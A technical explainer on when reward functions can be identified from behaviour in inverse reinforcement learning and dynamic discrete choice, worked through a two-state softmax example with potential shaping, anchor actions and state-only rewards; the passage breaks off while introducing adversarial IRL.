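# Identifiability of reward functions from behaviour, and whether likelihood training recovers them

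## What it means to recover a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts with one and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. An economist might use the inverse method to learn what workers value from their choices between job offers. An engineer who has no formula for good driving might use it to infer one from recordings of expert drivers. The usual approach is to build a model of the agent with an adjustable reward function, then adjust that function until the model gives the recorded actions as high a probability as possible. This always produces some reward function, but the question is when it is the one the agent had.

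The question predates the term "inverse reinforcement learning". *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of the underlying cost function. In economics, Rust described his study in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987) as solving the "inverse" of the usual maintenance problem. He had the replacement decisions and worked backwards to the objective. Ng and Russell brought the problem to machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they described it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

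### The softmax demonstrator

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a, which earns a reward r(s,a). The next state s′ follows with probability p(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so the agent's objective is the expected value of r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + ⋯. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The observer watches an agent, called the demonstrator, and tries to recover its reward from its behaviour.

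Cao and colleagues point out that if the demonstrator keeps returning to every state and trying every action, an observer with unlimited data can recover the policy π and the transition probabilities p exactly by counting. The remaining problem, inferring the reward r from π and p, involves no statistical estimation.

A demonstrator who maximised reward perfectly would, ties aside, take a single action in each state, which would show which action is best but not by how much. Real records are less consistent. Harold Zurcher, the maintenance superintendent in Rust's study, replaced bus engines at mileages from about 82,000 to 387,000, a range far too wide for a fixed mileage threshold.

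Much of the theory therefore assumes a softmax demonstrator (other names are Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised), who chooses according to

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

Here Q(s,a), the soft action value, is what the demonstrator stands to gain by taking a now and then carrying on in its usual way. V(s), the soft value, is what it stands to gain from s before it has chosen. The temperature λ sets how random the choices are: close to zero, the demonstrator nearly always takes the best action, and at very high temperatures it chooses almost evenly. The two values determine each other through the soft Bellman equation, which in two lines is

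Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over next states s′,

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summing over actions a.

The softmax policy is the best policy for an agent that earns, at every step, its reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). The entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action in a given state, and largest when all actions are equally likely. V(s) is then the highest total of discounted reward and bonus that the agent can attain from state s.

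For any given reward the equation has exactly one solution, because each round of substitution shrinks the gap between two candidate solutions to at most γ times its former size. So each reward leads to one policy. Running the map backwards is harder. Taking the ratio of two action probabilities gives

λ log(π(a|s)/π(a′|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′),

and from this an observer can read off by how much one action beats another. But Q lumps together the reward now and the value of everything that follows, and the frequencies alone don't separate them.

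### Two states, two actions

Suppose a world has two states, L and R, and two deterministic actions. *Stay* keeps the agent where it is, and *switch* moves it to the other state. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. The true reward is 0 in L and log 16 ≈ 2.773 in R (natural logarithms throughout), whatever the action.

Both states offer the same two destinations, so for either of them

V(s) = r(s) + log(exp(0.5 V(L)) + exp(0.5 V(R))).

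The second term is the same in L and in R, and subtracting leaves V(R) − V(L) = log 16 ≈ 2.773. Now consider the choice itself. Both actions earn the same reward on the spot, so only the discounted value of the destination matters, and there R leads by 0.5 × log 16 = log 4. The odds of ending in R are 4 to 1. From either state, the demonstrator chooses R 80% of the time. Solving for the levels as well gives V(L) = log 25 ≈ 3.219 and V(R) = log 400 ≈ 5.991, and hence the full set of numbers:

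| State | Action | Next state | r | Q | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | L | 0 | 1.609 | 0.2 |
| L | switch | R | 0 | 2.996 | 0.8 |
| R | stay | R | 2.773 | 5.768 | 0.8 |
| R | switch | L | 2.773 | 4.382 | 0.2 |

An observer with unlimited data knows the third column and the last one. The problem is to fill in the column headed r.

### The same model in econometrics

Econometricians derive the softmax rule differently, under the name dynamic discrete choice. In Rust's model, Zurcher knows things about a bus each month that the odometer doesn't show, and Rust represents them as a private shock ε(a) added to the reward for each action. Zurcher sees the shocks and always picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), so his choices look random only to someone who can't see the shocks.

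Suppose the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve that arises in the statistics of maxima) with mean zero and scale λ. Then the probability that action a has the highest total is exactly its softmax probability, and the average highest total is λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which is the soft value again. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that for λ = 1 the same reward and discount factor produce the same Q, policy and distribution of trajectories under both accounts. An observer who sees only states and actions therefore cannot distinguish an agent with private shocks from one that values entropy, however long the record.

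The two are quite different as accounts of how people decide. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both literatures, remark that it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. The economists' version also has a weakness, because it requires shocks to carry over from one month to the next only through what the observer can see. Rust admitted that this was a strong assumption, and his test rejected it for his four groups of buses combined, though not for one of the groups tested alone.

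### Copying, explaining, and getting the reward right

People fit rewards to behaviour for different reasons. Some only want to reproduce the behaviour. In Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), an expert demonstrates a task such as driving, and the learner infers a reward in order to learn the task. If the learner ends up driving well, it hardly matters whether its reward is the same as the expert's.

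A different aim is to find some reward that accounts for the demonstrator's behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the field's algorithms in similar terms, as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. This aim is less demanding than it sounds, because a softmax demonstrator is always explained by the reward λ log π(a|s), which is λ times the logarithm of its own policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows for λ = 1 that, under this reward, a soft value of zero in every state solves the soft Bellman equation and the resulting policy is the original one.

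In the two-state example, the log-policy reward assigns log 0.8 ≈ −0.223 to any action that leads to R and log 0.2 ≈ −1.609 to any action that leads to L. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly, but under it the demonstrator would be indifferent between being in L and being in R, whereas the true demonstrator values being in R 2.773 more than being in L. It is one of infinitely many rewards that fit equally well and differ from the true reward by a transformation called potential shaping.

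The most ambitious aim is to recover the reward the agent actually has. Cao and colleagues distinguish this from finding some reward that matches the observed policy.

### Why an explanation is not enough

Ng and Russell argue for inferring rewards because the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. This fairly describes the expert's real reward, but not every reward that fits the expert's behaviour, for a reason that comes from macroeconomics.

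In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued against using forecasting models to compare government policies. The equations in such a model consist of people's decision rules. The best decision rule depends on the conditions people expect, so a change of policy changes the rules and therefore the equations. In one of his examples, a model of the trade-off between inflation and output, suppliers produce more only when prices are higher than they expected. As long as inflation varies around a steady average, a statistician will find a stable relation between higher inflation and higher output. A government that raises the average to exploit that relation gets no extra output, because expectations rise as well. The forecasting model's good short-term forecasts were therefore not evidence about what would happen after the policy change.

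A policy in the reinforcement-learning sense is a decision rule of this kind. Suppose that in the two-state example *stay* now moves the agent and *switch* keeps it in place, and that the demonstrator knows this. An observer who had copied the old policy would predict *switch* in L and *stay* in R, each 80% of the time, and so would expect the demonstrator to land in L 80% of the time. The log-policy reward leads to the same wrong forecast, because its soft value is still zero everywhere and so its policy doesn't change. An observer with the true reward can solve the soft Bellman equation again under the new dynamics and correctly predict that the demonstrator will reverse its choice of actions and still end up in R 80% of the time.

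Rust's bus data provide a real but less tidy example. He fitted two models to the same replacement records, one in which Zurcher looks far ahead (a monthly discount factor of 0.9999) and one in which he ignores the future. At the price Zurcher paid for engine parts, $4,343, the two models predict the same number of replacements. At other prices their predictions differ, with demand falling much more steeply in the short-sighted model as engines become more expensive. Since the price had hardly changed in the past, a simple regression of replacements on price could not have distinguished the models. They also differ at the old price for engines with very high mileage, but Rust had few observations of such engines. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?*, later resolved discrepancies in the archived data and replicated Rust's twelve estimates and his six main tests of whether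 Zurcher was short-sighted.

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model for Google Maps, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. If the roads stay much the same, a reward that only explains past trips may well be enough for recommending routes. Rawat and Rust also describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could not directly show the effect of cutting it, so the economists needed the preferences themselves to predict what people would buy and to judge who would be better off.

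It is broadly true that only the true reward predicts behaviour after conditions change, with a few qualifications. Adding the same constant to every reward never alters a softmax policy, so a reward that differs from the true one only by a constant predicts behaviour equally well. Some changes also don't require knowing the true reward, since Rawat and Rust cite results showing that certain predictions are the same for every reward that fits. Even the true reward helps only if it stays fixed through the change and the demonstrator understands the new conditions. Lucas made this last point, arguing that outsiders can predict people's responses only when both sides share a view of what is coming.

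### What the claim requires

The likelihood of a reward is the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded actions, and training adjusts the reward to raise its logarithm. It is tempting to treat "training recovers the reward" as a single claim that is either true or false. It is several, and one can hold while another fails. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* states two of the relevant facts almost side by side: the true reward attains the best possible expected likelihood under the soft Bellman equation, and the data still do not single it out. The two-state example shows how. The true reward and the log-policy reward give every recorded action the same probability, so they tie for first place. The full claim needs five premises:

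1. Behaviour determines the reward, meaning that no other reward function under consideration produces the same policy in the same environment.
2. The true reward maximises the likelihood, meaning that with unlimited data no other reward gives the recorded actions a higher probability.
3. Gradient training reaches the maximum, meaning that small steps uphill from the starting parameters end at the highest likelihood and not at some lower resting place.
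4. The model can express the truth, meaning that some setting of its parameters equals the true reward exactly.
5. The assumed decision rule is the agent's own, meaning that the demonstrator really chooses by the softmax formula, with the temperature, discount factor and beliefs about transitions that the observer has written into the model.

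## Which rewards produce the same behaviour

The first of the five premises is that behaviour determines the reward. Whether this holds depends on the kind of data, not the method of analysis. If two reward functions produce exactly the same record, no algorithm can determine from that record which one the demonstrator had. A reward is identifiable from a kind of data when different rewards always produce different data. Otherwise it is only partially identifiable, and an observer can at most find the set of all rewards that would have produced the same record.

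We can therefore settle the first premise mathematically before anyone chooses an algorithm, and better training can't fix a failure of identifiability.

### Perfect demonstrators reveal little

Ng and Russell took up the problem for a demonstrator who always picks a best action. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* they characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, and they called the trouble "degeneracy", because there are so many of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, P_a the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a in every state, and P_π the matrix when it follows its policy π. Then π is optimal exactly when

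(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the long-run value of each state for an agent that follows π. So the condition is that the agent's action leads, on average, to states worth at least as much as those any other action would lead to.

In the two-state example, a perfect demonstrator always heads for R, and the condition reduces to r(R) ≥ r(L). We could infer only this inequality, even from an unlimited record of the demonstrator's behaviour. The true gap between the two rewards is 2.773, but a gap of 0.001 or a million fits equally well.

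If every state has the same reward, all policies are equally good, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. Amin and Singh point out that an agent with a constant reward may therefore act exactly like an agent with a reward that varies between states. An algorithm that always identified the first agent correctly would then have to misidentify the second, so their definition of successful identification makes an exception for constant rewards.

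They also prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. They treat this as a choice of units, like counting in dollars or cents, so they consider the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) to represent the same preferences. They call this ambiguity representational. They call a second, more troubling kind experimental, which occurs when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment but not in the one under observation.

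With two states and rewards that depend only on the state, units are all that remains open once we set the constant reward aside. A third state is enough to change that. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other, and call the new state M. A perfect demonstrator who likes R best still goes to R every time, and the observer never learns whether it prefers L to M. (Watching the same agent in a second environment, say one without R, would help, and the next section takes this up.)

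Even more rewards produce the same behaviour when the reward may depend on the action. Cao and colleagues mention rewards that are positive for the observed action and zero for the alternatives. If the positive value is the same in every state, such a reward always fits, since the demonstrator already receives the maximum at every step. If the value differs between states, the reward may not fit. Suppose the two-state demonstrator received 4 for switching in L, 1 for staying in R and 0 otherwise. It would then do better to give up the 1 and leave R so that it could collect the 4 again, so this reward does not fit a demonstrator who stays in R.

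Ng and Russell dealt with the degeneracy by adding a heuristic that favours the reward which most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. If the rewards in the two-state example depend only on the state and must lie between 0 and 1, the heuristic assigns 0 to L and 1 to R, whatever the true gap between them. This may be a sensible convention, but the size of the gap comes from the heuristic, not from the demonstrator's behaviour.

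### The exact result for a softmax demonstrator

A softmax demonstrator reveals more about the reward than one who never makes mistakes. It makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose, so the frequencies show how much the actions differ in value. If we double the true reward in the two-state example, a perfect demonstrator behaves as before, but the softmax demonstrator chooses R about 94% of the time instead of 80%. An observer who knows the temperature λ can therefore recover the scale of the reward.

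Not all noise is informative in this way. An agent that picks an action at random with probability 0.4 and otherwise takes the best one also ends up in R 80% of the time, so its record looks exactly like the softmax demonstrator's. But its mistakes have nothing to do with the reward, and the observer again learns only that r(R) ≥ r(L). The softmax record is more informative partly because the observer assumes that the demonstrator follows the softmax rule.

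Given that assumption, there is an exact description of what remains open. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′), summing over next states s′,

produces exactly the policy π and has v as its soft value. No other rewards produce π.

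Conversely, suppose some reward r produces π and has soft value V. The softmax formula implies that λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s,a) by r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) and solving for r gives the formula above, with V in place of v. So every reward that produces π belongs to the family.

To see that every member of the family really does produce π, pick any v, define r by the formula, and try v as a solution of the soft Bellman equation. The discounted terms cancel and leave Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The soft value that follows from this Q is

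λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s), summing over actions a,

because the probabilities add up to one. So v solves the equation, and since the equation has only one solution, v is the soft value. The resulting policy is exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ), which is π.

Cao and colleagues also give a count that makes the result plausible. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. That leaves |S| free numbers, the values v(s) for each state. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10,000 unknown rewards, and the policy leaves 1,000 dimensions undetermined. More data can't reduce this, because the count already assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly. One of the free dimensions is harmless, because raising v by c in every state just adds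 (1 − γ)c to every reward.

The missing numbers are the levels of Q in each state, since the policy determines only the differences in Q between actions in the same state. An observer who knew Q itself could compute V from it, then subtract the discounted value of the next state from Q to get r.

Econometricians knew the result in another form. Kang presents the work of Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as classical. In that work, the reward becomes identifiable once the observer knows the payoff of one action in every state. This fits the count, because one known payoff per state gives exactly |S| further numbers. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a counterpart to the result for problems with a fixed number of steps and very general, possibly continuous, states and actions.

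### Three explanations of the same choices

The two-state example has four rewards and two observed probabilities, so v(L) and v(R) can be chosen freely. The table shows three choices. The first recovers the true reward. The second sets both values to zero, which leaves the log-policy reward, λ log π. The third swaps the true soft values of L and R.

| State and action | π | True reward | Log-policy reward | Swapped-value reward |
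|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0.2 | 0 | −1.609 | 1.386 |
| L, switch to R | 0.8 | 0 | −0.223 | 4.159 |
| R, stay | 0.8 | 2.773 | −0.223 | 1.386 |
| R, switch to L | 0.2 | 2.773 | −1.609 | −1.386 |
| Soft value of L | | 3.219 | 0 | 5.991 |
| Soft value of R | | 5.991 | 0 | 3.219 |

For instance, the swapped-value reward for switching in L is −0.223 + 5.991 − 0.5 × 3.219 = 4.159.

All three rewards produce the same 80% and 20%, but they give very different accounts of what the demonstrator wants. Under the true reward, the demonstrator likes being in R and goes there for that reason. Under the log-policy reward, it is indifferent between the states and likes some actions more than others. Cao and colleagues observe that a constant soft value amounts to treating the demonstrator as myopic, and an agent with this reward would behave the same way if it ignored the future.

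Under the swapped-value reward, the demonstrator values L more than R by 2.773. It still leaves L most of the time, because the reward is 4.159 for leaving and only 1.386 for staying. Once in R, it seldom goes back, because the reward for going back is −1.386.

All three rewards give the record the same likelihood, so likelihood can't be used to choose between them. Most people would pick the first, perhaps because it depends only on the state. That could well be a good reason to prefer it, but it rests on an assumption about rewards that the record doesn't support.

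### Potential shaping

Any two rewards in the family differ by a potential-shaping term, Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′), where Φ is the difference between their soft values. For example, adding this term with Φ = −V to the true reward gives the log-policy reward.

It is easy to see why such a term has no effect on behaviour. Along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the extra rewards add up, apart from chance variation that averages out, to

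(Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁)) + γ(Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂)) + γ²(Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₃)) + ⋯ = Φ(s₀).

Everything after the first term cancels, so the agent receives Φ(s₀) in total whatever it does and has no reason to act differently. The converse also holds in the setting of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. If a reward never gives one action an advantage over another, under any policy, it consists entirely of potential shaping.

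The idea comes from a practical problem. Programmers who train an agent by reinforcement learning often add small rewards as hints, to help it find its way to a distant goal. Some hints backfire. Suppose a perfect agent in the two-state world has the true reward, and a programmer adds a bonus of 3 for moving from L to R. The agent now does best to shuttle back and forth, leaving R in order to collect the bonus for entering it again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known bugs of this sort to hints that are not potential-based. To make this one safe, the programmer would also have to charge 3 for each step of staying in R and 6 for leaving it. That corresponds to Φ(L) = 0 and Φ(R) = −6, and the agent goes back to staying in R. (They write the shaping term with the opposite sign, which makes no difference.)

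The theorem of Ng and colleagues is easily confused with that of Cao and colleagues, since potential shaping is the answer in both. Ng and colleagues show that only potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number are sure to preserve a perfect agent's behaviour in every environment. In one particular environment, many other changes may also preserve it. For example, raising the reward in R from 2.773 to 5 is not potential shaping, but the perfect two-state demonstrator still heads for R.

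Cao and colleagues keep the environment fixed and ask which rewards lead to a given softmax policy there. These rewards differ only by potential shaping, because a softmax demonstrator responds to reward changes that a perfect one ignores. This is the relevant result for an observer with a record from a single environment. A perfect demonstrator's reward is much more ambiguous in a single environment, so the 1999 theorem does not prove that it is identifiable up to potential shaping.

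### Comparing kinds of data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put results like these into a common framework. They treat each kind of data as a function f that maps a reward to what an observer with unlimited data would see. Two rewards are in the same class when f gives the same result for both, and the division of all possible rewards into these classes is called the invariance partition of f. A learning algorithm that fits the data perfectly will find a reward in the same class as the true one, but the data don't determine which reward in that class it finds.

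The same device describes what people do with a reward after they have learned it. Let g be the function that turns a reward into the thing they want, such as the best policy. This also sorts rewards into classes, and any reward in the same class as the true one will do. The data are good enough for the purpose if

f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂), for all rewards r₁ and r₂.

In other words, each class of f must lie within a single class of g, so ambiguity never shrinks along a chain of calculations. If the observer could compute the data from an intermediate quantity, such as Q, then rewards that agree on that quantity also produce the same data, and rewards that differ on it may too.

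Skalse and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the current state, the action and the next state, which introduces an ambiguity that doesn't appear in Cao and colleagues' formula. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 2 in one case and 0 in the other. While the transition probabilities stay fixed, the agent has no reason to behave differently. Skalse and colleagues call such a change a redistribution over next states. The term also covers arbitrary changes to the reward for transitions that never happen.

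The table compares what an observer who knows the environment, the discount factor and (for the softmax demonstrator) the temperature still cannot determine about the reward from each of the two kinds of policy.

| Change to the reward | Perfect demonstrator | Softmax demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant everywhere | Same policy | Same policy |
| Potential shaping | Same policy | Same policy |
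| Redistribution over next states | Same policy | Same policy |
| Multiply by a positive number other than 1 | Same policy | Different policy, unless all actions were equally likely |
| Make an inferior action even worse | Same policy | Different policy |

A softmax demonstrator's behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping, which includes adding a constant, and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues show that a perfect demonstrator's behaviour is consistent with any reward that keeps the same actions best. One can construct such a reward by assigning any new values to the states, setting the rewards of the best actions to match, and giving the other actions rewards low enough to keep them inferior.

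The set of rewards that produce the perfect policy is much bigger than the set that produce the softmax policy. In the two-state example, the softmax policy gives two equations for the four rewards, which leaves a two-dimensional family. The perfect policy gives only two inequalities, so all four rewards can vary independently within limits.

Skalse and colleagues assume that a perfect demonstrator uses every action that ties for best. This rules out a constant reward for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in a given state, because under a constant reward all actions tie and the demonstrator would use them all. Without that assumption, a constant reward would also fit the behaviour. They also use the name "Boltzmann-rational" for a slightly different agent from the softmax demonstrator, one that chooses noisily now but values the future as if it would choose perfectly from the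 next step on. The two agents' policies generally differ but leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward.

So far the observer has known the whole policy, but a real record contains only the states that the demonstrator visits. This makes little difference for a softmax demonstrator, which tries every action and so eventually visits every state it can reach. A perfect demonstrator, however, may avoid large parts of the environment. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in those parts can vary greatly but not arbitrarily. For example, if a perfect demonstrator in the two-state environment starts in R and never leaves, the observer has no data from L. But if rewards depend only on the state, L can't have a higher reward than R, or the demonstrator would have gone there.

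### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether it matters that different rewards can produce the same behaviour depends on what the inferred reward is used for. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) roughly distinguishes copying a demonstrator's behaviour, which doesn't require knowing their actual preferences, from understanding it, which does.

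The ambiguity of a softmax record does not affect the choice among policies in the same environment. Potential shaping changes the expected total reward of every policy by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting states. All the rewards that fit therefore give the same ranking of policies and the same differences between their totals. For example, if an agent starts in L and the entropy bonus is left out, the total for always going to R is 2.773 higher than the total for always staying in L under each of three rewards that fit. The two totals are 2.773 and 0 with the true reward, −0.446 and −3.219 with the log-policy reward, and 5.545 and 2.773 with the swapped-value reward.

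A perfect demonstrator's record is enough to find a best policy, since every reward that fits the record has the same best actions, but it is not enough to rank the other policies. In the three-state world above, the observer could not tell whether always going to L was better or worse than always going to M. Skalse and colleagues note that this ranking can matter in practice, because reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy.

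Shaping also has no effect at any other temperature. If the two-state demonstrator became more careful and its temperature fell from 1 to 0.5, the true reward and the log-policy reward would both predict odds of 16 to 1 in favour of R. The log-policy reward therefore contains information about the demonstrator's preferences between courses of action, as well as a record of its old behaviour.

A record of softmax choices doesn't determine how much better or worse off the demonstrator is in one state than in another. If someone moved the demonstrator from L to R, its soft value would rise by 2.773 under the true reward, stay the same under the log-policy reward, and fall by 2.773 under the swapped-value reward. The demonstrator's choices can't show which is right, because it makes every choice from the state it is already in. This is a problem for an economist who wants to know whether people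 are better off in one situation than in another, and for anyone who reads a fitted reward as a list of what the agent likes. The ambiguity can also affect predictions of behaviour after the environment changes, which a later section discusses.

Even the harmless cases depend on exponential discounting, because the terms in the shaping sum cancel only when the agent weights each step by the same factor γ relative to the one before. People often seem to discount hyperbolically, strongly preferring a reward now to one soon, but only weakly preferring the earlier of two distant dates. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* shows that when agents discount in this or other non-exponential ways, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information about the reward to identify even the correct optimal policy.

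## Assumptions that single out one reward

A softmax demonstrator's recorded behaviour does not determine the states' soft values, so any method that identifies the reward must also fix those values, either by assuming something about the reward or by collecting more kinds of behaviour. The assumptions differ in how much of the reward they recover and in whether the recorded behaviour could disprove them.

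### A known payoff for one action

Econometricians usually assume they know what one action earns in each state. In a model of shops opening and closing, for example, they might assume that a firm earns nothing while it stays out of the market. The action with the known payoff is called the anchor action, a₀, and its payoff in state s is r₀(s). Magnac and Thesmar showed that knowing r₀ is enough to determine all the other rewards, and Kang proves this in three steps for an anchor payoff of zero. *Identification and Anchors*, a documentation page for econirl, a software package that fits such models, extends the proof to any known payoff.

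First, the log-ratios of the observed frequencies, multiplied by λ, give the differences in Q between the anchor and every other action.

Second, there are two ways to write the value of the anchor action. The softmax formula gives Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + λ log π(a₀|s), and the soft Bellman equation gives Q(s,a₀) = r₀(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a₀) V(s′). Setting them equal leaves an equation in which V is the only unknown:

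V(s) = r₀(s) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a₀) V(s′).

It has exactly one solution, for the same reason as the soft Bellman equation.

Third, V gives Q for the anchor action, and the differences from the first step then give Q for all the others. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Suppose an observer of the two-state demonstrator assumes that switching earns nothing. The second step becomes V(L) = 0.223 + 0.5 V(R) and V(R) = 1.609 + 0.5 V(L), so V(L) = 1.371 and V(R) = 2.295. The third step then gives a reward of −0.924 for staying in L and 0.924 for staying in R, but the true values are 0 and 2.773. The assumption is wrong only in R, where switching earns 2.773, yet this error makes the estimates wrong in both states. With the correct rewards for switching, the same three steps recover the true reward exactly.

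### When an anchor is more than a convention

Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", which is correct as a statement about fit. Whatever payoffs the observer picks for the anchor action, the three steps produce a reward that reproduces the observed policy, so the observed behaviour can't show that the choice is wrong. The risk, according to econirl, is that a wrong anchor payoff gives a reward that fits all the observed behaviour but can still mispredict behaviour after a change.

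The table shows how often the two-state demonstrator would stay in R, once there, after three changes. It compares the results under the true reward with those under the reward from the wrong anchor.

| Change | True reward | Wrong anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| A charge of 1 for staying | 54% | 54% |
| Staying earns half as much as before | 40% | 67% |
| The two actions swap their effects | 80% | 39% |

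The pattern arises because the two rewards differ by potential shaping. A fixed charge changes both rewards by the same amount, so they still differ by the same shaping term and lead to the same policy. Halving some of the payoffs also halves part of the shaping term, and the result is generally no longer potential shaping. Changing the dynamics has a similar effect, because a term that cancels under the old transition probabilities may not cancel under the new ones.

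Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, examine this problem in economic models of firms that enter and leave a market. They assume that a firm's profit on its sales is already known from prices and quantities. That leaves three unknowns: the fixed cost of operating, the cost of entering and the scrap value that a firm receives when it leaves. For given market conditions, the data provide only two relevant numbers, how often outsiders enter and how often existing firms leave. Most applications therefore set the scrap value to zero, and others set the fixed cost to zero. In the paper's numerical examples, such a choice can reverse the sign of a predicted effect. The choice doesn't affect predictions about adding a known sum to a cost, but it can distort predictions about a change in how land prices evolve.

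*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) explains how the error arises. Wrongly setting the fixed cost to zero makes being in the market look more profitable than it is. The model then matches the observed choices only if its estimates of the entry cost and scrap value are also too high. If the government pays a percentage of every firm's entry cost, the inflated estimate makes the subsidy look very generous, and the fitted model predicts that firms will repeatedly enter and leave to profit from it.

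They also checked an anchor against outside evidence. An earlier model by Scott of whether American landowners plant crops had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added farmland resale prices, reasoning that the price of a field measures what its owner expects to gain from it, which choices alone do not determine. With the prices included, they rejected the zero costs. The original and corrected models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but responses in opposite directions to a rise in replanting costs that resembled a fertiliser tax.

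Kalouptsidi and colleagues also prove more generally that predicted behaviour doesn't depend on the anchor when a known amount is added to payoffs, or when an action becomes unavailable and no states disappear with it. It usually does depend on the anchor when one group of agents receives another group's payoffs. Predictions about how much better or worse off people will be can depend on the anchor even when predictions of behaviour don't.

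Calling most anchors "normalisations" is misleading, because changing the anchor does more than change the units. An anchor is harmless if the intended prediction doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, the observer needs a reason to believe the payoff it assumes, such as a market price.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

A different approach is to assume that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. All actions in a state then earn the same on the spot, so the demonstrator can prefer one to another only because of where it leads:

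λ log(π(a|s)/π(a′|s)) = γ Σ (p(s″|s,a) − p(s″|s,a′)) V(s″), summing over next states s″.

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy if and only if these equations have a solution V. The solution determines the reward up to a constant if the actions' effects vary enough that only constant functions have, in each state, the same average next-step value under every action.

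In the two-state example, the choices in L and R both give log 4 = 0.5 (V(R) − V(L)), so the soft values differ by 2.773. The formula for equivalent rewards gives r(R) − r(L) = log 0.8 − log 0.2 + 0.5 × 2.773 = 2.773, which is the true difference.

The assumption is partly testable, because the two equations for one unknown could have disagreed. If the demonstrator also lost 1 unit of reward each time it switched, the odds in favour of R would be about 7.4 times as high in R as in L, which no state-only reward could produce. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the values that come closest to solving the equations, which roughly minimises how much the reward depends on the action.

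However, a record that passes the test doesn't prove the assumption. The log-policy reward produces the same 80% and 20%. If that were the demonstrator's real reward, the method would still give a gap of 2.773.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine built the state-only assumption into a training method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It trains two models in turn. One is a policy that imitates the demonstrator. The other is a classifier that estimates whether a given transition came from the demonstrator or from the imitator. With λ = 1, the classifier's estimate that it came from the demonstrator is

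exp(f)/(exp(f) + π̂(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here π̂ is the imitator's policy, and g and h are functions the classifier learns. g is meant to match the reward, and h the soft value.

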